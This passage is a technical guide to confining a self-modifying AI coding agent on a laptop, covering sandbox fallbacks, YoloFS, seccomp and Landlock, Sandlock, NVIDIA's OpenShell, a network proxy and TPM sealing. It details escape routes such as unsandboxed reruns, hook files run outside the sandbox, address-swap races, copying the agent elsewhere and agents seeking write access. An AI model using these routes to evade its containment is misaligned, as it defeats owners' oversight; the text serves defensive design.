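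If the user sets Cursor's "Read access" setting to "System", commands can also write to the machine's own temporary directories. According to an earlier version of Cursor's documentation, sandboxed commands could read the file system, and commands on the user's allowlist could skip the sandbox.

These details change quickly. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex as using Landlock on Linux, but Codex now uses bubblewrap by default and falls back to Landlock where bubblewrap's features are unavailable.

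### When the sandbox fails or blocks a command

A sandbox may fail to start because a component is missing. On recent versions of Ubuntu, for example, bubblewrap needs an extra security profile, as rootless Docker sometimes does. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, although a setting makes it exit instead. Codex's permission profiles, which are still in beta, block a command if the platform can't enforce the chosen policy.

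A security module should also fail closed, meaning that it refuses to run when it can't set up its protection. Otherwise the owner may believe for months that a limit is in place when it isn't. The Linux kernel documentation recommends that programs using Landlock apply whichever rights the running kernel supports and drop the others, so that they still work on older machines. That is reasonable when Landlock is only extra protection, but the laptop's launcher should check the kernel's Landlock version and stop if the kernel doesn't support every right in the policy.

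The decision is harder when the sandbox works but blocks something the user needs. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox didn't fit the work, for example by blocking a test suite or a build. A user who can't work may turn the sandbox off permanently, so offering to rerun the command outside it seems like a fair compromise.

But a rerun removes every limit, including those that had nothing to do with the failure, and the person approving it may have stopped reading prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Another 31 reports, which may overlap with those 80, involved prompts that didn't show what the command would do. Zhong and colleagues also gave Codex 11 tasks in which an ordinary command caused hidden damage. Each time, Codex's sandbox blocked the command, and Codex then asked whether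 to run it outside the sandbox, showing the command but not the damage. If people accept these requests as readily as Claude Code users accept permission prompts, the sandbox would only have delayed most of the harm.

A Claude Code user might create a rule that always allows a particular command, expecting it to run in the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks the command, the same rule lets Claude Code retry it outside the sandbox without a prompt.

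For a self-modifying agent, it is better to leave the command blocked and widen the policy only as much as the task requires. If a build needs a cache directory, the owner can add that directory to *W* and run the build again without exposing the SSH key. Anthropic likewise recommends adding a writable path rather than exempting a whole tool from the sandbox. The policy is in the core, so the agent can't add the path itself.

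The drawback of failing closed is that an agent working overnight may stop at the first missing directory and do nothing until morning. OpenAI's settings for its own use of Codex forbid running without a sandbox but let a reviewing model decide on requests for wider access. This avoids tiring the user with approval requests, but the reviewing model can be wrong.

### A file system that can undo changes

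Zhong and colleagues propose asking the user fewer questions and making most mistakes reversible. Their system, YoloFS, is a Linux file system that sits on top of the existing one. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS keeps the change in a separate area. The agent works with the changed version, but only the user can commit the session, and the real file stays as it was until she reviews and commits it.

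After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command changed. If the agent finds a change it didn't intend, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS checks reads before they happen. Each path can have a rule to allow access, make the files read-only, refuse access or ask the user. If the rule is to ask, YoloFS pauses the program, shows the user the path and the operation, and refuses access if she doesn't reply in time. She can decide whether a build may read her SSH key much more easily than she can evaluate a shell command, which in the tests was up to 330 characters long.

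The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the 11 tasks with hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, including one where a code formatter deleted documentation. In the other three, the agent accepted the changes. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. The real files were still intact in all three, so the user could have rejected the changes.

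They also ran 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file:

| Configuration | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS roughly halved the interruptions for Claude Code but did no better than Codex. A program automatically approved every request, so the test doesn't show whether people would make better decisions with YoloFS. The projects in the damage tests also had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A user who has to review thousands of changed files at the end of a day might well commit them all without reading them.

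The protection also depends on the source of harm. An agent that has made a mistake has good reason to reverse it, but an agent controlled by injected text may not. Only the read rules and the user's review protect against such an agent. YoloFS can't take back anything that has left the machine.

YoloFS is only slightly slower than the ordinary file system. Its speed in reading and writing large files was within 2%, and a long session of work on the Linux kernel took only 3.5 seconds longer, the time needed to commit over 100,000 files. However, the owner has to trust the 2,700 lines of C that YoloFS adds to the kernel and its 8,000 lines of Rust outside it.

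### Weaknesses that remain

Given the defaults above, broad read access is probably the most common weakness. An owner can block the agent from reading particular files, but secrets are often in files nobody thought to list, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. Codex can block files by name pattern, but on Linux it looks for matches before the sandbox starts, so it could miss files added later, and it may search only to a limited depth.

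The remedy is to refuse all reads by default and allow only *W* and *R*. Codex's workspace profile does almost exactly this, and Claude Code has a setting that blocks reads from the home directory and other places where users keep files. If a command needs a credential, Claude Code can give it a placeholder and have a program outside the sandbox substitute the real value in requests to approved servers.

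Shared writable directories are a less obvious problem. If the agent and the user's other programs all write to /tmp, the agent can alter a file that another program is about to read, or read private data that another program has left there. Bubblewrap can give the agent an empty temporary directory instead. The agent should also have its own package cache for the same reason, although some packages will then have to be downloaded more than once.

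The hardest weakness to remove concerns files, such as hooks and editor tasks, that the agent may write and a trusted program later runs outside the sandbox. All three products therefore protect some of these files even inside the workspace:

- Claude Code protects hooks, shell start-up files, editor settings and its own configuration.
- Codex makes the project's entire version-control directory read-only, along with its own settings.
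- Cursor protects hooks, the version-control configuration and some editor settings.

Codex's rule is the simplest to check, but it stops the agent from committing its work from inside the sandbox. Zed, another code editor, blocks the same directory and doesn't even let the agent request access to it. Claude Code protects less of the directory, so commits work, though some merges fail when they need to replace a protected file.

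Exempting a tool from the sandbox can reopen the same route. An owner might let Docker's compose tool run outside the sandbox, since Docker doesn't work inside it. The tool takes its instructions from a project file that the agent can edit, so the agent would in effect choose what runs without restrictions. Before exempting the tool, the owner should move that file from *W* to *R*, along with any other file the tool acts on.

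No list can cover every such file, because users often ask the agent to write build scripts and tests. The project's code should therefore still run under the agent's account, as described earlier, and inside the sandbox.

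## Restricting processes, system calls and network connections

The file policy keeps the malicious build script away from the user's SSH key, but the script can still read the project's source code and send it to any server on the internet. File rules leave four kinds of action open:

- **Starting programs.** A faulty script can keep starting copies of itself until the laptop stops responding.
- **Interfering with other processes.** A process can normally end other processes under the same account. On many systems it can also attach to them as a debugger and read their memory, including any passwords.
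- **Asking another program to act.** Many developers run a background program that holds their SSH key and uses it for any program that asks. A script that can contact it can log in to other computers without opening the key file.
- **Sending data out.** The agent can upload anything it can read.

The agent's separate account already protects the user's own processes and her key-holding program, which accepts requests only from her account. It does not limit the agent's network access or how many programs it can run, and it does not protect services that accept requests from every account.

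### Limits the kernel applies to every process

A process namespace gives a group of programs its own list of processes. A program inside it can't see the processes outside, so it can't name one in a request to end or debug it. Without a namespace, the agent can usually list every process on the laptop along with the command that started it, which sometimes contains a password. Bubblewrap can create the namespace when it sets up the agent's view of the file system. On Linux 6.12 and later, Landlock can also stop a process from signalling programs outside its sandbox, though it doesn't hide them.

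Before applying Landlock, the launcher sets the no_new_privs flag, which prevents it from gaining new privileges through programs such as sudo. No process can clear the flag afterwards. The flag does not affect services already running with administrator rights.

A seccomp filter is a list of rules that the kernel checks at each system call. The rules can test which call the program is making and the numbers passed with it, but not a file name or network address, because the program passes only the location in memory of that name or address. Seccomp therefore suits rules that don't depend on names or addresses, such as a ban on all debugging.

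NVIDIA's OpenShell has a filter of this kind. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, written for an earlier version, lists what it blocks:

- debugging other processes or reading their memory
- mounting file systems and creating user namespaces, which can help a program break out of a container
- loading code into the kernel, or submitting work to it by routes that avoid the usual system calls
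- Bluetooth and raw network packets, though not ordinary internet connections

A list of forbidden system calls is easier to maintain than a list of forbidden commands, because a kernel has only a few hundred calls and the agent can't add to them. Kernel updates can add new calls, so the owner should review the list after each major update.

Linux control groups can limit the total memory and number of processes used by a program and everything it starts. These limits mostly protect the user's other work from accidents. If they are too low, large builds will fail.

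Every child process inherits the namespace, the flag, the filter and the control group, along with Landlock's rules. But a program that another service starts at the agent's request is not the agent's child, and may run without these restrictions. Scheduled jobs are one example, so the owner should block the agent's account from creating them.

The launcher must apply the limits in the right order because some block the steps needed to set up others. OpenShell enters the agent's network namespace while it still has administrator rights, switches to an ordinary account, applies Landlock, and then installs the full seccomp filter. It switches accounts before applying Landlock because switching relies on system files that Landlock then blocks access to.

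### The gap between checking a request and carrying it out

Suppose the owner allows connections only to one package registry. A seccomp filter can't read the destination address, but it can pause the call and pass it to a supervisor, a separate program that examines the request. The simplest version works like this:

1. A program asks the kernel to connect, and points to the place in its memory that holds the address.
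2. The kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor reads the address, recognises the registry and approves.
4. The kernel resumes the call and reads the address again from the program's memory.

Between steps 3 and 4, another thread of the same program can replace the address, so that the kernel connects to a different destination from the one the supervisor approved. The launcher's hash check had the same flaw when the interpreter read a file again after the launcher had read it, because the file could change between the two reads.

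The supervisor can make the connection itself so that the program can't redirect it after the check. It copies the address once, checks the copy and connects to the copied address using a duplicate of the program's socket. The original call never resumes, so later changes to the program's memory have no effect.

Starting a program is harder, because the supervisor can't do it on another process's behalf. It can instead freeze every thread and process that shares the memory holding the request, read the request, and let the call continue before anything can alter it. Landlock is the best way to restrict file paths, because the kernel finds the file and applies the rule in a single operation.

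### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses all three methods in a Linux sandbox for commands that an agent runs on a developer's machine. It needs no administrator rights. It assigns each decision to the earliest mechanism that can make it reliably. If a decision can be made before the program starts, such as which directories it may read or which system calls are forbidden, Sandlock converts it into Landlock or seccomp rules that the kernel enforces alone. If a decision depends on what the program does, such as which address it connects to or which method a web request uses, the kernel passes that type of call to a supervisor.

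When neither can decide safely, Sandlock blocks the operation. For example, it stops the new program from starting if it can't freeze the processes that share memory. It also requires Linux kernel 6.12 or later.

The supervisor can tighten the limits during a run. Installing packages usually requires the network, but running the project's tests often doesn't, so the supervisor can withdraw network access when it detects that the test program has started. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a program's name for security, since hostile code can rename a tool or reimplement it. In their design, the name only signals a new phase of the work, and the rules on files and connections restrict what the code can do.

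#### Separate permissions for each stage

Prompt injection is most dangerous when one process can read private data, receive untrusted text and send messages out. Sandlock can split a task into stages with different permissions and pipe each stage's output to the next.

Suppose the user wants the agent to compare public bug reports with a private customer list. The task can be split into two stages. The first downloads the reports and can't read the list. The second reads both but has no network access, so a malicious report might distort the comparison but couldn't make the agent send the list to an attacker. If the second stage uses a remote model, the module has to relay messages between the agent and the model, and the model's provider will see the list.

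Sandlock limits what each stage can do, but not what passes through the pipe, so a compromised stage can still send misleading text to the next one. Sandlock also doesn't check whether the stages separate the right things, which is left to the person who designs them.

#### Reversible file changes

Sandlock can delay applying a command's file changes until the command finishes. By default, the supervisor intercepts calls that write, rename or delete, and directs the changes to a separate directory. The original and changed files appear to the command as a single tree. Afterwards, the changes can be committed, discarded or kept for inspection. YoloFS does something similar but adds code to the kernel. Sandlock doesn't, but its supervisor has to handle many file operations. Wang and Zheng give no speed figures for this mode, though they offer a separate file system, BranchFS, that avoids routing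 these operations through the supervisor.

If a script uploads a file and then deletes it, Sandlock can reverse the deletion but not the upload. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until someone commits the stage. This would work only for requests where the script can continue without a reply.

#### Speed

The tests ran on an ordinary workstation with a six-core processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. Redis is a database that handles many small requests.

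| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a trivial program | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finish | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |
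| Round trip for a 256-byte message, checked by the supervisor | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs (no supervisor) |

Start-up overhead matters because agents run many short commands. Over 200 commands, Sandlock's 5 milliseconds per command would add about a second, while starting a new Docker container for each command would add nearly a minute. Keeping one container running would avoid most of the Docker delay.

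The Redis differences are within the normal variation between runs, but that test used Sandlock's fixed rules, so the kernel did almost all the checks. The last row better shows the delay from rules for particular hosts, which send each message through the supervisor. The extra 35 microseconds is negligible compared with a model call, which takes 0.1 to 10 seconds.

#### What Sandlock leaves out

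Sandlock gave the expected result in all ten checks of what it should allow and refuse. The checks show that the rules work as described, but not that they withstand a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws, side channels (information leaked through timing and similar effects) and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. They still recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

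Sandlock's limits on memory and processes are weaker than control groups, because its supervisor tracks usage by watching system calls, and some memory growth doesn't go through those calls. The limits are good enough to contain buggy code. On the laptop, the system service that launches the agent can set control groups anyway.

Sandlock also looks up each approved host's address once at startup, so nobody can later redirect the name to another machine. If a service changes its address during a long session, it would presumably be unreachable until the next start.

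For a self-modifying agent, Wang and Zheng's most important assumption is that the agent's runtime is trustworthy. They expect the runtime to choose the permissions for each command, so an agent that could edit its runtime could give itself broad permissions. On the laptop, the core should make that choice instead. The agent can ask the launcher to run a stage, but the launcher takes the stage's permissions from a list the agent can't change.

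### OpenShell

NVIDIA (2026) launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which includes OpenShell, after several AI companies reported that agents had broken out of test environments. The company argues that the web became safe to use when browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages, and that agents need a similar layer of protection.

Abdollahi and colleagues, who built Airlock on OpenShell, describe its main parts:

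- The **gateway** is the only part the user deals with. She uses it to create agents, set their policies and supply credentials.
- The **supervisor** checks one agent's network requests and opens the real connections.
- The **broker** (unrelated to the update broker for memory) is a small process in the agent's sandbox. It starts the agent, restricts its files with Landlock and uses seccomp to intercept its network calls.
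- The **compute driver** sets up the sandbox and the supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers. It also builds an outer fence that blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside the sandbox. Moving the supervisor outside is a clear improvement, for the same reason that the laptop's module had to be moved out of the agent's program.

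#### One web request

Suppose the agent wants to read a bug report from the site that hosts the project's code:

1. The agent's program tries to connect to the site. The broker intercepts the call and forwards it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor looks for the site in the network policy. If it isn't there, the supervisor refuses the connection.
3. The supervisor examines the web request itself. The policy can allow the agent to read reports but not to change them, even though both use the same site.
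4. The request contains a fake credential. The supervisor replaces it with the real one.
5. The supervisor opens its own connection to the site, sends the request and passes the reply back.

The broker shares the sandbox with the agent, so a hostile agent might take it over. That would gain the agent little, because a forged request still has to pass the supervisor's checks and the fence blocks any attempt to bypass the supervisor.

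Most web traffic is encrypted, so the third and fourth steps require the supervisor to decrypt it. The earlier version of OpenShell does this by creating a certificate for each sandbox and making the agent's programs trust it. The owner must therefore trust the supervisor with the full content of those connections. Programs that accept only their own certificates need an exception, and the supervisor can check only the destination of their connections.

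#### Keeping credentials outside the agent's process

If a credential is in the agent's process or files, any program the agent runs may be able to read it, including a malicious dependency. The agent might also accidentally copy it into a log or a message to the model. Whoever obtains it can use it from another computer, where none of the module's limits apply, even after the agent has stopped.

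The agent holds a fake credential that is useless outside the supervisor. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the supervisor replaces it with the real one only after checking both the request and the agent's right to use that credential. The agent can still misuse the service through the supervisor, so the owner should also create credentials with narrow permissions. A read-only credential, for example, limits the damage even if the supervisor's rules are wrong.

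A site might repeat a credential in its reply, so Abdollahi and colleagues suggest using credentials tied to one connection, or a private key that is never sent with the request.

The same applies to the key for the agent's model. OpenShell handles model calls separately and adds the key itself. NVIDIA advises against also listing the provider's site as an ordinary destination, because an attacker could then have the agent use a different key and send data to the attacker's own account with the trusted provider.

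#### Defaults and policy changes

OpenShell refuses connections to unlisted destinations by default. In the version NVIDIA's guide covers, however, the more detailed rules about web requests start in audit mode, which records violations but doesn't block them. Audit mode is a sensible way to discover what the agent needs, provided the trial uses nothing private and only accounts where an unwanted change would do no harm. The owner has to turn on enforcement afterwards. The guide's default for Landlock also lets the sandbox start without file restrictions if the kernel doesn't support them. A designer who wants the sandbox to fail closed needs the strict setting.

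An agent can ask for access to another site. If the owner approves, the permission lasts until she deletes the sandbox, so approvals build up over a long project. OpenShell now includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a proposed policy stays within limits the owner has set. If the policy doesn't, the prover can give an example of an action that would exceed them.

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes a test of policy changes in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository over 12 sessions totalling nine hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. NVIDIA ran the test itself and used a single target, but the result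 supports adding a mechanical check after a model approves a policy change.

### A process and network policy for the laptop agent

The laptop agent can use the same arrangement on a smaller scale. The launcher gives it a process namespace, prevents it from gaining new privileges and installs a seccomp filter like OpenShell's. A control group limits the agent and its children to, for example, 500 processes and half the laptop's memory.

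The launcher also runs the agent in a network namespace whose only exit leads to a proxy, which is part of the security module and runs under the module's account. The namespace is needed because a program can ignore its proxy settings.

| Destination | What the proxy allows | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | Calls to the model | The module adds it |
| The package registry | Downloads | None |
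| The site that hosts the code | Reading this project's code and bug reports | The module adds a read-only one |
| The laptop itself and the local network | Nothing | None |
| Everything else | Nothing, unless the owner adds it | None |

When the user asks for a new library, the package manager downloads it as usual. If a script in the package tries to send the source code to an unlisted server, the proxy blocks the request. If the script tries to shut down the security module, it can't find the module's process. After the agent finishes a change, the user reviews it and uploads it from her own account.

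The proxy should also look up host names for the agent and refuse unlisted ones, because a lookup alone can send data to whoever runs the domain's name server.

The main inconvenience is testing web applications. The user's browser can't reach a server that the agent starts inside its namespace until the owner opens a path to it. Other programs on the laptop may then be able to reach the server too.

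Containers are a more serious problem. The earlier advice was to run a rootless Docker daemon under the agent's account, which protects the user's files. But containers run as child processes of the daemon, not the agent, so they don't inherit the agent's network limits if the daemon runs outside the agent's sandbox. Running the daemon inside the sandbox is difficult because it has to mount file systems and create user namespaces. An agent that needs containers should therefore have a virtual machine with its own daemon, and the proxy should run outside it.

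### Kernel defects, broad permissions and local services

All of these controls, including the proxy, depend on the laptop's kernel, so one serious flaw there could defeat them all. Installing kernel updates promptly reduces this risk, and so does the seccomp filter, because the agent can't exploit a flaw in a part of the kernel it can't reach. Running the agent in a virtual machine gives stronger protection, provided the security module and its proxy stay outside it. On some of its servers, NVIDIA adds a monitor called Sentry, which runs on a separate processor in the path between the agent and its model. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry can isolate an agent that tries to leave its sandbox, but Sentry needs hardware that laptops don't have.

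Broad network permissions are likely to cause more trouble than kernel flaws, because exploiting them takes no special skill. Many customers share the same large sites, so a rule that allows a whole site may also allow an attacker's page on it. The owner should allow only specific hosts, methods and paths, and recreate the sandbox occasionally to clear old approvals. Even a download request sends out a little data in its address. The proxy can limit the length and number of requests, but it can't eliminate this leak while the agent has any network access. Private files that a task doesn't need should therefore be kept out of the sandbox or confined to a stage with no network access.

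An agent that can send requests to a privileged local service may be able to get around the other limits, because the service acts with its own permissions rather than the agent's. The Docker daemon is the clearest case, but services that install software, manage the network or hold keys pose the same risk. Programs reach these services through socket files, through sockets that have a name but no file, or through the laptop's internal network address. Bubblewrap can hide the socket files from the agent, and giving the agent its own network namespace closes the other two routes.

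Because the proxy runs outside the sandbox, it could reopen the last route by forwarding requests for the laptop's internal address to the user's own services. OpenShell blocks that address, and no setting can override the block. If the agent needs a local service, the owner can put a small program in the core that offers only the required function, such as restarting one test database, and checks each request before passing it on.

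## Binding the agent to one machine

The accounts, kernel rules and proxy that limit files, processes and network connections are set up on one laptop. If someone copies the agent's directories to another computer, the copy runs without those limits. Machine binding tries to prevent this by letting the agent run only on one host in an approved configuration.

Designers use the term for three different aims:

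- **Detecting a changed host.** The agent shouldn't start if someone has replaced the laptop's kernel or altered its firmware, even though it is still the same laptop.
- **Preventing a copy from running elsewhere.** The agent's files shouldn't work on another computer.
- **Proving to others which host is running.** A service that the agent contacts should be able to confirm that a request comes from the approved laptop.

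A measure can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. For example, a service that recognises the laptop can reject requests from a copy of the agent on another machine, but the copy can still work on any files that were copied with it.

### What a hardware identifier shows

The built-in module read a hardware identifier, such as a serial number, and exited if it didn't match the recorded one. This check does little for any of the three aims.

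The identifier stays the same when someone replaces the kernel, so the check wouldn't detect that change. The module also gets the identifier from the operating system, and an altered system can report any value. But a repair that replaces the mainboard could stop the agent unnecessarily.

The check doesn't stop a copy from running either, because whoever runs the copy can delete the check. On the laptop, the owner can keep the agent from deleting the check by moving it into the module's account. But on another computer, the person who made the copy is the administrator and decides which checks run.

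The identifier is weak proof to a service because it is just text, and anyone who has seen it can send it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, uses the phrase "the witness is also the suspect" to describe the general problem with relying on software to verify itself.

An effective check has to depend on a secret that someone who copies the disk can't take along.

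### How a TPM measures the machine

A TPM holds such secrets in a chip or firmware component. It also has a set of registers that record what the machine has started. Programs can't write a chosen value to a register. They can only extend it:

new value = H(old value followed by measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the measurement is usually the hash of a program or setting. During a measured boot, each component measures the next one before starting it. The firmware measures the boot loader, which then measures the kernel.

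Real registers typically hold 256-bit values, but a toy rule shows the pattern. Let the new value be the last two digits of 7 × old value + measurement, starting from 0:

| Component | Approved system | Altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware (measurement 12) | 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader (35, or 36 if altered) | 19 | 20 |
| Kernel (48) | 81 | 88 |

The kernel is identical in both columns, but the final values differ because each depends on everything measured before it. They also depend on the order of measurement, so measuring the kernel before the boot loader would give 59.

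The toy rule isn't secure, because an attacker with the altered boot loader could report a measurement of 41 instead of 48 and still arrive at 81. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement. The boot registers return to their starting values only when the machine restarts.

A TPM only records what happens, so it records a hostile kernel in the same way as a good one and does not stop it from starting. The record also depends on the firmware code that makes the first measurement, because if that measurement is false, the later values are worthless.

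Register 0 covers the firmware, and register 7 covers the settings for Secure Boot, which checks signatures on the software that the firmware starts. According to the systemd project, whose software starts most Linux systems, its boot loader adds hardware information from the firmware to register 1. This information is a more reliable fingerprint than an identifier that the running system reports, but a hardware upgrade may change it.

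### Sealing a secret to the measurements

Sealing gives the measurements an effect. systemd-devel's *PCR signing / enrolling on UKI and validation by systemd-cryptenroll* describes how Linux uses it for disk encryption, and the laptop's launcher can do the same for the agent:

1. The launcher creates a random key and uses it to encrypt the module's credentials and the agent's memory.
2. The TPM encrypts this key with another key that only that TPM can use. It attaches a policy that lists the required register values. The launcher stores the result, the sealed key, on disk.
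3. At each start, the launcher gives the sealed key back to the TPM. If the registers match the policy, the TPM returns the original key. If they don't, the launcher has no credentials to work with and doesn't start the agent.

Replacing the kernel changes the TPM's register values, so the agent fails to start. A copy of the agent on another computer also fails to start, because it has the sealed key but not the TPM that can open it.

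The register values are the same for every account, however. Any program on the laptop that can reach the TPM and read the sealed key could unseal it, so the owner should give only the module's account access to both. The launcher can also extend one of the registers with an arbitrary value as soon as it has the key. The registers then no longer match the policy, and nobody can unseal the key again until the laptop restarts. If the module crashes, the owner then has to restart the laptop as well as the module.

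### Proving the machine's state to a service

Sealing proves nothing to anyone outside the laptop. For that, the laptop needs attestation. Suppose the user's employer has a server that lets the agent read private code only while the laptop is in an approved state:

1. The server sends a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs the number together with a hash of the selected registers, using a key that never leaves the TPM.
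3. The server checks the signature, the number and the register values.
4. If all three are correct, the server grants access for a short time.

The random number proves that the reply is fresh. Without it, someone could record a reply before altering the kernel and send it again afterwards. The server must also verify that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM. It usually does this by checking the manufacturer's certificate, which requires trusting the manufacturer.

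A hostile kernel on the laptop could change the result, so the program that checks the attestation reply has to run somewhere else. Attestation adds little for an owner who uses no outside service to check it, and that owner can rely on sealing.

#### A demonstration on an emulated TPM

Sokolov tested this kind of exchange on a TPM emulated in software. The TPM's signature covered the registers, a random number and a hash of the agent's recorded result.

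| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Approved state and a new random number | Accepted |
| A different measurement for the model | Rejected, because the registers didn't match |
| An old reply to a new random number | Rejected as out of date |
| A forged result attached to a valid reply | Rejected, because the signed data didn't match |

These results show that the protocol can work, but not that real hardware would resist an attack. Sokolov also used a simplified verifier, an invented agent record and a made-up measurement in place of a real model file. The tests included only one form of each kind of failure.

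In a follow-up, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) sent the evidence to Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison rejected altered results and damaged signatures but accepted an old reply as current. Its report repeated the new random number, which wrongly suggested that Veraison had compared it with the number in the old reply.

Both of Veraison's TPM components lacked the comparison, while the three components Sokolov checked for other kinds of hardware included it. After Sokolov added one line of code and a short policy, Veraison rejected the same old reply. In July 2026, a Veraison contributor proposed a change that makes the signed number available for comparison but doesn't include the policy that compares it. Anyone who sets up a verifier should therefore send it an old reply and confirm that the verifier rejects it.

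#### Which parts of the agent to measure

On the laptop, the launcher should measure the agent before starting it, because a self-modifying agent that measures itself could record the hash of an approved version while running another. In *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026), each of two scripts puts the hash of its own source file into a TPM register and proves the value to the other. The paper notes that this doesn't show that the hash came from the script actually running.

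The launcher doesn't need to measure everything the agent can edit. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that attests only a wrapper program, which checks everything passing into and out of the agent. The agent is a private input and isn't measured. Similarly, the laptop can attest its kernel and protected core while the agent's prompts and tools change. This lets the service verify which limits apply to the agent, but not predict how the agent will behave within them.

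If the service does need to know the agent's version, it can measure in layers. For cloud agents, Bodea and colleagues measure the platform first and later add measurements of only the new parts, such as the model, the policy and the result of a task, so a change to the agent doesn't require measuring the whole system again.

### False stops after updates

Updates change the registers just as tampering does. Suppose the laptop gets 2 firmware updates and 12 kernel updates a year, and the owner approves 50 changes to the agent. Suppose also that the updates arrive separately, that the launcher measures the agent's files, and that the policy accepts only one fixed set of values. The number of mismatches is then:

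2 + 12 + 50 = 64 a year

This is about one harmless stop every six days. If someone tampers with the laptop once in five years, the owner will see 320 harmless stops for each one caused by tampering. She would probably give up investigating them long before the real one.

The simplest improvement is to take the agent's adaptable files out of the TPM policy and let the core check them against its own list of hashes. This removes 50 of the stops. The other 14 need a more flexible policy.

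#### Signed policies

A signed policy contains a public key instead of fixed register values. The TPM accepts any set of values that the holder of the matching private key has signed. If the Linux distribution signs the expected values for each kernel, and the owner signs those for each agent change she approves, this prevents 62 of the 64 stops. The other two, caused by firmware updates, still occur unless someone signs values for those updates.

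| Policy | Firmware | Kernel | Agent | Stops a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values for everything | 2 | 12 | 50 | 64 |
| Fixed values, with the agent's files left to the core | 2 | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| Signed values for the kernel and agent | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In return, the owner has to trust everyone who holds a signing key. A thief with the distribution's key could sign a hostile kernel. If the owner keeps her own key on the laptop, a program with administrator rights could use it to sign an altered agent.

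As with the core, a valid signature doesn't prevent a return to an old version. *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (2026), from the Linux distribution openSUSE, explains that someone can copy old boot files back onto the disk and the TPM will still accept their signed policy. openSUSE now prefers systemd-pcrlock, which predicts the next register values and stores the policy inside the TPM. A new policy replaces the old one, so the old boot files stop working. Some TPMs lack the necessary feature, although it has been in the standard since 2016.

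With this tool, the owner has to trust anyone who can change the stored policy. According to *systemd-pcrlock(8)*, the tool normally creates a PIN for changing the policy and stores it encrypted, but the owner can also choose a recovery PIN that allows changes. The laptop also makes the predictions itself, so an attacker who controls it during an update could presumably store a policy that accepts the attacker's kernel.

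Arch Linux's *systemd-pcrlock* advises relaxing the firmware part of the policy before a firmware update and creating a new policy afterwards. This could prevent the last two stops, but the policy doesn't protect against firmware changes in the meantime. The owner could instead leave register 0 out of the policy. A contributor to ArchWiki's *Talk:Trusted Platform Module* cites systemd's advice to do so for most uses, because firmware updates are routine and usually harmless. The policy would then also fail to detect a hostile firmware change, unless that change affected another register.

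An owner who wants both a local policy and the distribution's signed policy can split the key in two and seal one part under each. Slides from a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for free-software developers, suggest this because TPMs can't easily combine the two kinds of policy directly. An attacker would then have to defeat both policies, but a fault in either would stop the agent.

#### A recovery key

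A recovery key opens the encrypted data without the TPM, so a mismatch delays the owner instead of locking her out permanently. If each recovery takes ten minutes, she would spend 20 minutes a year on two recoveries and more than ten hours on 64.

Anyone with the recovery key and a copy of the disk can open the agent's data on any computer, despite the binding. The owner should keep the key off the laptop and use it only when she knows which update caused the stop.

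False stops happen in ordinary use with BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. After an update in April 2026, some users had to enter a recovery key when their computers restarted. Windows Central's *This update broke BitLocker for me* reports that this affected only a limited number of devices with an unusual TPM policy. Microsoft fixed the fault in Windows 11 in May, but Windows Report's *Windows 10 KB5094127 May Trigger BitLocker Recovery Key Prompt* describes the same problem after a Windows 10 update. The user has to enter a 48-digit key, but the prompt should appear only once.

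How an update is delivered can also matter. Dell's *System Triggers a BitLocker Recovery After Updating the BIOS to Version 1.2.0* says that on three Dell laptop models, the firmware update caused a recovery prompt when it came through Windows Update, which hadn't paused BitLocker first, but not when it came through Dell's own software.

Without a recovery key, a false stop can destroy data. A Linux user wrote on ArchWiki's *Talk:Systemd cryptenroll* that he had updated his firmware without saving the key and had to reinstall the system.

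### Credentials that stay in the hardware

Sealing protects a password while it is stored on disk, but the module has to hold the password in ordinary memory to use it. A key that never leaves the TPM is safer, but it works only if the service accepts a signature instead of a password.

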